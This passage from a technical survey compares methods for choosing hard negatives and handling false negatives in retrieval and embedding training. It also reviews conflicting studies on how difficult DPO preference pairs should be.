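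Negatives remain standard in multimodal embedding models, which place images and text in one space so that a written query can find a picture or a scanned page. *U-MARVEL* (2025) reports that training on all the hard negatives often led to collapse, and attributes this to false negatives in noisy datasets. To avoid this, it discards candidates whose similarity exceeds a threshold, keeps the hardest of the rest, and mixes them with ordinary in-batch negatives.

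*NeoMME* (2026) describes a similar procedure for visual documents. The first round of training uses only in-batch negatives. The resulting model finds 32 candidates for each query, and a second round samples seven negatives from them. The training code drops any candidate that scored at least 98% as high as the positive. If the positive scored 0.80, the cut-off is 0.784. Like FaceNet's semi-hard rule, this excludes every negative that the model ranks above the positive. It removes many false negatives, but it also removes the model's worst genuine mistakes, which Cai and colleagues found useful. The scores come from the first-round model and stay fixed, so the filter can't correct its early errors.

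Other developers change the loss. *LLaVE* (2025) trains large language-and-vision embedding models with a hardness-weighted contrastive loss, continuing the approach of Robinson and colleagues.

*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (October 2026), a controlled comparison, finds that no single technique gives consistent gains. Filtering out false negatives can leave a batch too easy, and mining hard negatives without a filter brings in false ones. Building batches from examples that are likely to confuse each other doesn't guarantee a hard negative for every query. B3 combines all three techniques and scores 69.0 on MMEB, a benchmark for multimodal embeddings, well above any of them alone. Removing any one lowers its score. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues, in which the best negatives were both hard and correctly labelled.

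### The same control for preference pairs

An equivalent experiment with preference pairs would vary the similarity of the two responses while keeping the labels correct. Maths problems would suit it because a program can check the answers. Each pair would contain a correct solution and one with a wrong final answer. In one dataset, the wrong solution would be identical to the correct one except for a single error and the resulting change in the answer. In the other, it would take a different approach. The researcher would match the two datasets on response length and on the probability of the responses under the reference model, then train a model on each.

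The researcher could add false negatives by reversing a known share of the labels in both datasets. If similar pairs did harm only after the reversal, the result would match the one for images. If they also did harm with correct labels, the cause would have to be something like the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues describe. The researcher should measure both the model's accuracy on new problems and the probability of the chosen responses, since likelihood displacement can be harmless.

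Published experiments cover parts of this design. Razin and colleagues fixed the labels in their tests with "No" and "Never", but they trained on one prompt at a time and measured probabilities rather than general ability. When they sorted larger datasets by similarity, they kept the datasets' existing labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compares ways of choosing the rejected response, such as picking one at random from all but the best, but this varies quality without holding similarity fixed. It is uncertain whether anyone has run the full control.

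## Experiments in retrieval and text embedding

Cai and colleagues could identify the false negatives in image training because every ImageNet picture has a class label. Search datasets, by contrast, typically mark one passage that answers each query and leave the rest of the collection unmarked, because nobody could check all of it. MS MARCO, a standard collection of web queries and passages, has 503,000 training queries and 8.8 million passages, so labelling every pair would take more than four trillion judgements.

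A dense retriever embeds every passage in advance and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and looks up the nearest vectors, which is fast even for millions of passages. But it never processes the query and the passage together. A cross-encoder does, and it scores relevance more accurately, but it has to run once for every query-passage pair, so engineers use it only on short lists. Several methods for cleaning up mined negatives rely on a cross-encoder.

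Karpukhin and colleagues treated every unmarked passage as irrelevant by default. Three of their five question sets came with answers but no marked passages, so they used BM25's highest-ranked passage containing the answer as the positive. Like their choice of BM25 negatives, this relies on matching strings, which is easy but crude. If the answer is "1942", string matching can select a positive that mentions 1942 for an unrelated reason, or a negative that gives the correct date as "the year after Pearl Harbor".

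### From keyword search to the model's own mistakes

Karpukhin's group built DPR, a dense retrieval system that found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. BM25 did so for 59.1%. This comparison tests dense retrieval as a whole, but the group also varied the negatives used in training. Adding one BM25 negative per question to the in-batch negatives improved accuracy substantially, and adding a second made no further difference.

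Later systems mined negatives with the retriever itself. In *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, Zhan, Mao and colleagues compare several kinds of negatives on MS MARCO passages. Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). A query scores 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top 100. An error is an irrelevant passage that ranks above a relevant one, and the last column counts at most 200 errors per query:

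| Negatives | MRR@10 | Recall | Errors per query | Errors, capped at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch | 0.264 | 0.837 | 679 | 43.2 |
| Random, from the whole corpus | 0.301 | 0.853 | 659 | 39.3 |
| BM25 | 0.309 | 0.813 | 2,432 | 46.4 |
| ANCE | 0.338 | 0.862 | 1,448 | 37.3 |
| STAR | 0.340 | 0.867 | 1,128 | 35.8 |
| STAR, then ADORE | 0.347 | 0.876 | 1,037 | 34.4 |

ANCE, which mines with the current model every 10,000 steps, scored 0.029 higher than BM25 negatives. The contribution of BM25 negatives is less clear. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that scores on this benchmark rise from 0.261 with in-batch negatives to 0.299 with BM25 and 0.330 with ANCE. But in the table, negatives drawn at random from the whole corpus scored 0.301, nearly as high as the table's BM25 negatives, and had better recall. Much of the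 gain from in-batch to BM25 negatives may therefore have little to do with hardness. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhan and colleagues trained the in-batch and random-negative models themselves but used published BM25 and ANCE models.

Random negatives led to the fewest errors overall, but ANCE put the right passage near the top more often. Zhan's group attributes this to what each method minimizes. Training with random negatives minimizes the total number of errors, because the chance that a randomly drawn negative is an error is proportional to that total. A few very difficult queries can dominate the total, and with the random-negative model, 0.2% of queries produced 60% of all errors.

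Suppose one query has its answer in 11th place and another in 100,001st, and each negative ranked above an answer counts as an error. Moving the second answer up to 90,001st place removes 10,000 errors, though no user would notice, while moving the first to the top removes only ten. If training uses only the 200 highest-ranked negatives, the second query counts for 200 errors either way, so removing the first query's ten errors reduces the total more.

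This also counts against the ANCE paper's explanation that hard negatives mainly speed up convergence. The model trained with random negatives made less than half as many total errors as ANCE, so it had evidently converged on a different objective.

### Why fixed negatives go stale

BM25 negatives stay the same throughout training, and ANCE's stay the same for thousands of steps at a time. The loss pushes these passages down the ranking, but it doesn't depend on which passages take their place. In the worst case, a model could rank the positive above every negative on its list, reach zero loss, and still rank millions of other passages above the positive. Zhan and colleagues cite two earlier groups who found that fixed hard negatives brought no benefit or made the ranking worse.

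Zhan's group tested for this problem on MS MARCO documents, starting from a model already trained on BM25 negatives. They refreshed the list of negatives every 5,000 steps and compared it with the documents that the model currently ranked highest. The overlap never reached 70%, partly because dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which changes the ranking. Ranking quality fluctuated with the refreshes and was usually lower than with random negatives. It rose steadily when they retrieved new negatives at every step. But ANCE's good results show that refreshed lists can work, and Zhan's group concedes that careful tuning may reduce the fluctuations.

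Retrieving new negatives at every step normally takes too much computation, because each update changes the embeddings of all the passages. ADORE, one of the two methods Zhan's group proposes, freezes the passage encoder, so it embeds the corpus once and trains only the query encoder. This way, the top-ranked passages at each step are the current hardest negatives. ADORE raised the in-batch model's MRR@10 from 0.264 to 0.316 and the BM25 model's from 0.309 to 0.329. It also uses a loss that weights each error by its effect on the ranking metric, but the fresh negatives alone brought a large improvement in an ablation.

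Their other method, STAR, keeps a fixed list of negatives but adds the other passages in the batch as negatives with a small weight. When the fixed negatives become too easy, their loss shrinks and the batch negatives make up most of the loss, which rules out the worst case. STAR matched ANCE's MRR@10 after 33 hours on one GPU, whereas ANCE took 645 hours on four. So adding a small share of roughly random negatives can replace a lot of the refreshing of hard negatives.

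*Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation*, by Yuksel, Rau and Kamps (2025), better isolates the effect of refreshing the negatives because almost everything else in the set-up stays the same. They adapt a retriever trained on MS MARCO to new subjects, such as research on COVID-19. A language model writes queries for documents in the new collection. A cross-encoder scores each query against its own document and against a mined negative, and the retriever learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores.

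The standard version of this method mines its negatives once, before training. Yuksel's version mines them again every 30,000 steps, using the retriever being trained. The results are measured in nDCG@10, which is higher when more relevant documents are in the top ten and when they rank nearer the top. Across 14 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks, the average rose from 46.4 to 47.7, with gains on 13 of them. The largest gain was 4.4 points, on a dataset of COVID research. The score fell by 1.9 points on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments. On a second benchmark, the share of queries with a relevant result in the top five rose from 64.5% to 65.2%.

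On three datasets, refresh intervals from 10,000 to 100,000 steps gave broadly similar scores, and nearly all of them beat the fixed list. The exception was on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where refreshing every 10,000 steps scored 66.1 and the fixed list scored 66.4. The first refresh also raised the mined negatives' cross-encoder relevance scores more than any later refresh did. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from replacing the original list once.

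This method also gives some protection against false negatives. If a newly mined document answers the query, the cross-encoder scores it close to the positive and the retriever learns to keep the two scores close, whereas ANCE would push that document away. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes another common procedure, in which engineers train a retriever, mine negatives with it, discard it and train a new one from scratch on those negatives, repeating the cycle until performance stops improving.

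### Correct answers among the hardest negatives

RocketQA (2021) estimated from a manual check that 70% of top-ranked unlabeled passages were actually positives, according to a survey by Wischounig and colleagues. Such passages become false negatives when mined, so the retrieval system rescores mined passages with a cross-encoder and drops those that are probably answers. It reached an MRR@10 of 0.370 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.330 for ANCE. The survey attributes this gain to removing false negatives, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the filter's share is unclear.

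*WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) compares hard and random negatives more directly. The team trained a multilingual retriever on 1.25 million examples in 20 languages, drawn from the questions and answers on websites' FAQ pages. For each question, BM25 found 200 candidate answers and a cross-encoder rescored them. Using the four highest-scoring candidates as negatives gave worse results overall than using random negatives. On MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, the starting model had an nDCG@10 of 30.6 in English. Training with random negatives raised it to 37.2, while training with the four hardest lowered it to 23.8. In Arabic, the hardest negatives improved the score from 36.1 to 40.3, but random negatives raised it to 50.5.

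They also tried a filter modelled on RocketQA's, which removed candidates that the cross-encoder scored above 0.9 or below 0.1, and drew four negatives at random from the rest. This worked better than taking the top four, but random negatives still did better overall. Learning the cross-encoder's score differences, as Yuksel's retriever does, gave the best results in most languages other than English but lowered performance in English.

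FAQ pages probably contain more false negatives than most collections. The question "Will it be painful?" makes sense only on the podiatrist's website it came from, and an answer from another clinic might fit just as well. Nearly 60% of the pairs are about travel and hospitality, where many websites presumably answer the same questions. Dinzinger and colleagues also stopped removing near-duplicate questions in this version of the dataset.

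Like SimANS, their filter is meant to keep negatives of medium difficulty. TriSampler, which the survey describes, selects negatives that are about as far from the query as the positive is, but clearly different from the positive. The second condition should help avoid false negatives, since two passages that answer the same question often resemble each other.

Missing labels distort the evaluation too. On one set of documents with only 43 test queries, every dense retriever that Zhan and colleagues tested had lower recall than BM25 (0.317 at best, compared with 0.395). They suggest that the dense retrievers may have found many relevant but unlabelled documents. If so, missing labels penalize a retriever for correct answers in both training and testing.

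### The 95% rule

NV-Retriever, a 2024 embedding model, uses the same kind of filter as the visual-document model NeoMME. A scoring model rates the positive and the mined candidates. At the setting that Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, the filter drops every candidate that scores at least 95% as high as the positive.

If the positive scores 0.60, the cut-off is 0.57. Of four candidates with scores of 0.63, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.41, the first two exceed the cut-off and are removed, so the one scoring 0.55 becomes the hardest negative. If the positive scores 0.90, the cut-off is 0.855 and all four stay. A fixed cut-off would treat both cases alike, although a passage scoring 0.63 is much more likely to be a false negative when the positive scores only 0.60.

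The 95% rule depends on the scale of the scores. *MoganColBERT-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) reports that a Turkish language model gave two random sentences a similarity of 0.98 before it was tuned for search. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the cut-off with that model would be at most 0.95, and the rule would reject practically the whole corpus. Negative scores reverse the rule's effect. If a cross-encoder gives the positive a raw score of −2, the cut-off is −1.9, and passages that score slightly higher than the positive stay in.

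As with NeoMME, the filter also discards the scoring model's worst mistakes. A language model that reads the passages might be able to tell these mistakes from the correct answers.

### Relabelling with language models

Thakur and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to recheck mined negatives and correct wrong labels, a method they call RLHN. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with an open model, Qwen3-32B. For each passage, the model first copies a snippet that helps answer the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks the snippets by how well they answer the query. ARHN relabels passages that rank above the labelled positive as positives, removes those that rank below it from the training data, and keeps passages without a snippet as negatives.

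ARHN relabels a mined negative as a positive for a query about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance. The original positive gives the year Congress formally adopted it, 1942. The mined passage answers the query more precisely, giving June 22, 1942 as the date Congress officially recognized it.

Choi's group trained the same small embedding model on each version of the data and tested it on 16 BEIR datasets, seven of them from subjects absent from the training data. The scores are average nDCG@10:

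| Treatment of the negatives | 7 unseen subjects | Other 9 datasets | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.573 | 0.508 |
| 95% rule | 0.431 | 0.572 | 0.511 |
| RLHN | 0.445 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| ARHN, removal only | 0.427 | 0.574 | 0.510 |
| ARHN, relabelling only | 0.432 | 0.572 | 0.511 |
| ARHN, both | 0.446 | 0.579 | 0.521 |

The 95% rule had almost no effect, and most of its small gain came from Touché-2020, a dataset of arguments. RLHN and the full version of ARHN improved results on unseen subjects by about 0.02. Nearly all of ARHN's lead over RLHN came from the other nine datasets, where ARHN did slightly better than no treatment and RLHN did slightly worse.

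ARHN's two operations worked much better together than separately. Perhaps relabelling alone trains the model on inconsistent labels, because some partly correct passages become positives while similar ones remain negatives. The full method also raised the average score of a much larger LG embedding model from 0.546 to 0.554, although that model's original training had already used a form of hard-negative mining with an adaptive margin.

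When a weaker language model, Qwen3-8B, did the relabelling, the average score fell to 0.501, below the score for untreated data. Qwen3-8B relabelled or removed seven of every ten negatives, compared with about four for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each training example was supposed to contain seven hard negatives, so some of the drop may come from having too few left.

Neither judge agreed closely with people. Choi and colleagues asked two assessors to label 500 pairs of queries and negatives and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The cases were difficult, since every query in the sample had at least one negative that a language model had flagged. The difference in kappa between the two models is small compared with the difference in outcome, so a modest improvement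 in agreement does not reliably predict whether relabelling will help.

### What released embedding models do

Nemotron ColEmbed V2 is a family of NVIDIA models that retrieve document pages using images of the pages. For each query, an internal NVIDIA model mines similar pages, the 95% rule filters them, and training uses two of the remaining pages as negatives. The largest model ranked first on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for this task, in February 2026.

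That ranking is weak evidence for the filter, because the recipe also balances the training data across topics, adds translated queries and averages the weights of separately trained models. Moreira and colleagues measured the effect of the averaging, which improved accuracy by 0.8% to 1.5%, but they took the mining rule from NV-Retriever. They report that Qwen3-Embedding, Gemini Embedding and EmbeddingGemma also use weight averaging. Leaderboard scores therefore can't show how much of any of these models' accuracy comes from its negatives.

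MoganColBERT-TR, a small Turkish retriever from August 2026, filters its candidate hard negatives in three ways. Its developers made most of their training pairs by matching a document's title with a passage from the same document, and they split long documents into two passages. The second passage also ranks high for the title, so they use a mask to exclude passages from the same document. They also skip the ten highest-ranked candidates and any with a similarity above 0.95.

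This 0.95 is a fixed ceiling, so it is much more lenient than the 95% rule. If the positive's similarity is 0.80, the 95% rule removes candidates from 0.76 upwards, while the ceiling removes only those above 0.95, which are probably near-duplicates. Yılmaz and colleagues justify each filter with the cases it catches. For example, a query may have more than ten relevant documents from different sources, and skipping the top ten would not remove the rest. This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.95.

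A cross-encoder scores the positive and seven negatives for every query, and the retriever learns from these scores. The developers also track how often the cross-encoder ranks the positive above all seven negatives. If that rate drops, false negatives are probably getting through the filters. This check takes little extra compute, and other developers could copy it.

### Hard positives

A positive can also be hard, if it looks unlike the anchor. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, train embeddings for online debates so that a person's statement lies close to other statements that person would agree with. Ordinary embeddings do this badly because they respond to wording. One of the paper's examples begins "It should be legal" and argues that religion has no place in politics. In a standard model, this statement had a similarity of 0.87 to a copy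 with "legal" changed to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", but only 0.82 to a paraphrase of the original opinion.

They started with 2,000 synthetic opinions and had GPT-4o write four new statements for each. Two kept the opinion and two reversed it, and in each case one stayed close to the original wording and the other did not. A hard positive expresses the same opinion in different words, while a hard negative expresses the opposite opinion in similar words. Blair's group trained the embedding model on each combination:

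| Positive | Negative | Word overlap with anchor (positive, negative) | Real debates (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 0.12, 0.70 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Easy | Hard | 0.91, 0.70 | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| Hard | Easy | 0.12, 0.12 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Easy | Easy | 0.91, 0.12 | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| No training | | | 65.2 | 48.3 |

Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model places the correct one of two statements closer to the anchor. The real debates are 11 datasets of people's own statements and their votes or ratings on other people's statements. The hard test uses new triplets made in the same way as those in the first row. This favours models trained on that kind of data, so the real debates are the better evidence.

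On the real debates, compared with training on easy pairs, using a hard negative added 2.5 points, using a hard positive added 1.7, and using both added 4.2, the sum of the separate gains. On the hard test, even easy pairs raised accuracy by 23 points, so much of the improvement came from training on opinions at all. The hard negative accounted for most of the further gain.

The overlap figures suggest why the difficulty of both the positive and the negative matters. An easy positive shares more words with the anchor than a hard negative does, so the model could get the answer right by counting shared words. Word overlap favours the wrong answer only when both are hard. Blair and his co-authors prove, for a simplified scoring function, that training on such triplets favours giving less weight to wording. But overlap doesn't fully explain the results, because the combination in the third row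 did worse than the one in the second, even though its word overlap doesn't indicate which answer is right.

Training on hard examples can also go on too long. Blair and colleagues stop after 46 steps on 750 triplets because they expect a fully trained model to give wording a negative weight, which would make it treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

Their loss is −log σ of the difference between two similarities, the same form as the DPO loss. Switching to InfoNCE with 16 negatives per anchor barely changed accuracy on real debates (68.6% instead of 68.7%), so the data mattered more than the loss. Wrong labels reduced accuracy mostly on hard cases. When the researchers swapped the positive and negative in 30% of the triplets, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.8% on real debates, but from 80.0% to 64.1% on the hard test. Average accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore hide a serious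 labelling problem.

In preference training, a hard positive would be a chosen response that is better but lacks features common in good answers, such as a friendly tone or greater length. Pairing it with a response that is friendly and detailed but wrong would associate those features with the wrong answer.

### Refreshing and checking preference pairs

A fixed preference dataset can become outdated for the same reason as a fixed list of passages. DPO makes the rejected responses in the dataset less likely, but its loss doesn't measure which other bad answers have become more likely. Developers can refresh the data by sampling new responses from the current model and having a judge compare them. If preference training works like the training of Yuksel's retrievers, a few refreshes may be enough.

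New preference pairs need more labelling than new passages. Most passages in a collection are irrelevant to any given query, so a search engineer can treat a new one as a negative and check only the top of the ranking. Neither of two new answers from the same model can be assumed to be worse, so a judge has to compare every pair.

The other practice worth borrowing is having a stronger judge recheck the hardest examples. In the earlier example with 90% ranking accuracy and 10% flipped labels, the implicit reward contradicts the label on 18% of pairs, and half of those labels are wrong. If a stronger judge relabels only these pairs and is right about 90% of them, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the judge is right about 60%, the share falls only to 8.2%, and if it is right about less than half, the share rises.

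The judge's accuracy on the disputed pairs matters most, and it is probably lower than its average accuracy. A developer could measure it by having people label a few hundred of these pairs, as Choi's group did with passages. Besides keeping or reversing a label, the judge can drop a pair whose responses are about equally good, much as ARHN drops partly correct passages. If the judge gives scores, the developer can instead keep the pair and require only a small lead for the preferred response, as Offset DPO does. This is similar to training a retriever on a cross-encoder's score differences.

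## Experiments on how hard a preference pair should be

Researchers define the hardness of a preference pair in several ways, which makes their experiments difficult to compare, but nearly all of them use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The language models that judge these comparisons tend to favour long answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. Win rates below are length-controlled unless marked "raw". Their standard errors are often one to two points, so small differences mean little unless they recur.

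### Picking the rejected response from hundreds of samples

A common way to make preference pairs is to sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this method gets worse with many more samples. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, its win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

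To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They kept seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. The best combination was usually a chosen response at μ + 2σ and a rejected one at μ − 2σ. No dataset made a model worse than it was before DPO.

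They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 23.8% before DPO:

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 (%) | Chosen: μ + 2σ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with small reward gaps did badly. When the chosen response is the best one, the win rate hardly changes as the rejected response moves from the mean down to μ − 2σ, but it drops by seven points when the rejected response is the worst one. If the rewards are normally distributed, the worst of 400 responses lies about 3σ below the mean, so the gap grows only from about 5σ to 6σ in this last step. The larger gap therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps the worst response is often broken in some unusual way, or its reward score is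 wrong.

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, because pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that a large reward difference saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. But this argument uses the reward model's scores where the DPO loss uses implicit rewards. The quality gap can affect the implicit rewards only indirectly, through how fast the model learns the pair.

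Their practical recipe is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. With this recipe, all four models improved as the number of samples grew, except that one dropped slightly between 100 and 200 samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed rewards it averages about μ − 1.2σ. The results in the table barely change over that range, so the difference shouldn't matter much.

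### Pairs that models learn last

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues measure how hard a pair is for DPO itself. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this for three random splits and call each pair's average loss its validation loss. A high value means that models trained on other pairs still rank this one wrongly. Validation loss closely matches a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a model reliably ranks a held-out pair correctly. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs and across sizes from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

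The experiments on Selective DPO, which trains on only the easier preference pairs, used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback and from Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. For every model on both datasets, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Once the hard pairs were removed, ordering the rest from easy to hard made little difference. On the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Selective DPO gave Mistral a win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and gave Llama 24.9%, compared with 18.2%.

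Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. Performance peaked after about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own ranking of the pairs than with the 3-billion model's.

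They argue that label errors are not the main problem, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the decline. But reversing all of those labels helps only if most of them are wrong. For example, if 30% were wrong before, 70% are wrong afterwards. When they reversed only the labels that a reward model disagreed with, DPO's win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama.

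The researchers' printed examples suggest that a pair can also have a high validation loss because it contradicts the preferences in the rest of the dataset. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is in the voice of an excitable character who giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, a gushing response about World Cup tickets is chosen over a plain, correct "Yes". The researchers say that two of these three hardest pairs have wrong labels. Examples from around the 60% mark, where performance began to decline, fit the capacity explanation better. Their labels were right, but they required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

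Removing hard pairs can also weaken a skill. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral solved 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO with 50% of the pairs. Keeping 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the missing maths pairs and partly to correct answers given in the wrong format.

### Near-ties

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues measured hardness by the rating gap, the difference between the scores that language models gave the two responses when the dataset was built. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and sets with smaller gaps produced lower win rates. DPO on 2,000 pairs with equal ratings lowered Llama's win rate from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, depending on whether both responses were good or both bad, but raised Mistral's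 slightly, from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%.

Their method, MixDPO, doesn't discard the near-ties. It runs DPO on the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then switches to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses of the near-ties. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
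| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| MixDPO, near-ties are about a tenth of the data | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, near-ties are 18,653 pairs | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, near-ties are 30,653 pairs | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised training on all chosen responses | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The supervised stage helped only when it covered a small share of the data. When it covered half, most of DPO's benefit disappeared. In a separate comparison, the small supervised stage gave a clearly higher win rate than dropping the near-ties, so the chosen responses in those pairs contain something useful.

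The gain depends heavily on which pairs count as near-ties. When Pang and colleagues used the second-hardest tenth of pairs for the supervised stage and kept the hardest tenth for DPO, the win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. It was 7.1% when they measured hardness by a reward model's scores and 8.8% when they used the distance between the responses' embeddings. Both were lower than for plain DPO, although these two runs also used a lower learning rate. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language-model judge, MixDPO with Llama did worse than DPO on both reported scores (16.6% against 20.4%, and 26.3% against 31.2%).

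### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They take a version of Llama-3-8B that has already been through preference training, together with its reference model, and compute the chosen response's lead in implicit reward for every pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest lead and use them to train a different model, Tulu 3 8B, whose win rate was 2.6% before DPO. For comparison, they cut Selective DPO to 10% of the data too:

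| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | Lowest lead, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 19.9 |

The hardest tenth of pairs beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on each dataset. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction. On Skywork, the whole procedure, including scoring the pairs, took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on all pairs.

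Qi and colleagues justify the method by saying that DPO's gradient is largest when the lead is near zero, but the pair weight keeps rising as the lead becomes negative. The lead is also computed with the scoring model, not the model being trained, which starts with a weight of one half on every pair. And because they rank pairs by the signed lead, they don't necessarily select pairs with a lead near zero. If the scoring model scores the rejected response higher in more than a tenth of the pairs, the method selects only the pairs where it does so by the widest margins.

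### Explaining the conflict

| Study | Measure of hardness | Source of the scores | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Small reward gap | A reward model | 21 combinations of positions | Small gaps did badly, but the worst response was a poor choice too |
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | Models trained on the other half of the data | Easiest 50–60% against all pairs | Hard pairs hurt |
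| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Small rating gap | Language models | Three levels of gap | Hard pairs hurt DPO, but their chosen responses helped |
| Qi and colleagues | Low lead in implicit reward | A separate model, already preference-trained | Hardest 10% against a random 10% and all pairs | Hard pairs helped |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Reward gaps and rating gaps describe the quality of the responses, while a lead describes how a DPO-trained model ranks them. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between rating gap and validation loss. Gao and colleagues found that reward gaps overlap so much between easy and hard pairs that they predict little. They can both be right, because a correlation that is clear across 60,000 pairs can still predict poorly for any one pair. Results for near-ties therefore don't contradict those of Qi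 and colleagues.

Gao and Qi, however, use almost the same measure. Validation loss is −log σ(lead), so a lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a lead of zero gives 0.69 and a lead of −2 gives 2.13. The pairs with the highest loss therefore have the lowest lead, and one group discards these pairs while the other keeps them.

The choice of dataset can't fully explain this, since both groups used UltraFeedback, but they kept different amounts of it. Gao and colleagues kept 50%, warning that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones. Qi and colleagues kept 10%, and at that level Selective DPO did no better than random selection on any of their four datasets. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the method as Gao's group uses it. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as relying on policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the procedure Gao's group published.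 Pairs of medium difficulty might work better than the easiest or hardest ones.

Cleaner labels could make hard pairs more useful, and Gao's results partly support this. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla-7k. But they did damage on Argilla-7k too, and Qi's hardest tenth of UltraFeedback beat a random tenth without any label correction. Most labels in Qi's hardest tenth were probably right, because a set of mostly reversed preferences would be unlikely to beat a random one.

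The difference between the scoring models seems the most promising explanation. Gao's scoring models learned from the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that conflicts with the rest of the data, such as the gushing response about the World Cup. Qi's scoring model learned its preferences from other data, so a low lead marks a preference that the model hasn't learned but that the dataset may teach consistently. If it does, training on such pairs could be efficient. Qi and colleagues got similar results with three scoring models, though only when training reward models, and all three had learned their preferences from other data. A direct test would score one dataset in both ways and train the same model on the easiest, middle and hardest tenths of each ranking.

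Even if everyone agreed on a measure, a fixed cut-off might not transfer between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap exceeds a margin, set at a percentile of the gaps in the data. On a dataset with small gaps, raising the percentile to 99.9 made the model repeat itself. On one with large gaps, lowering it to 95 weakened the results.

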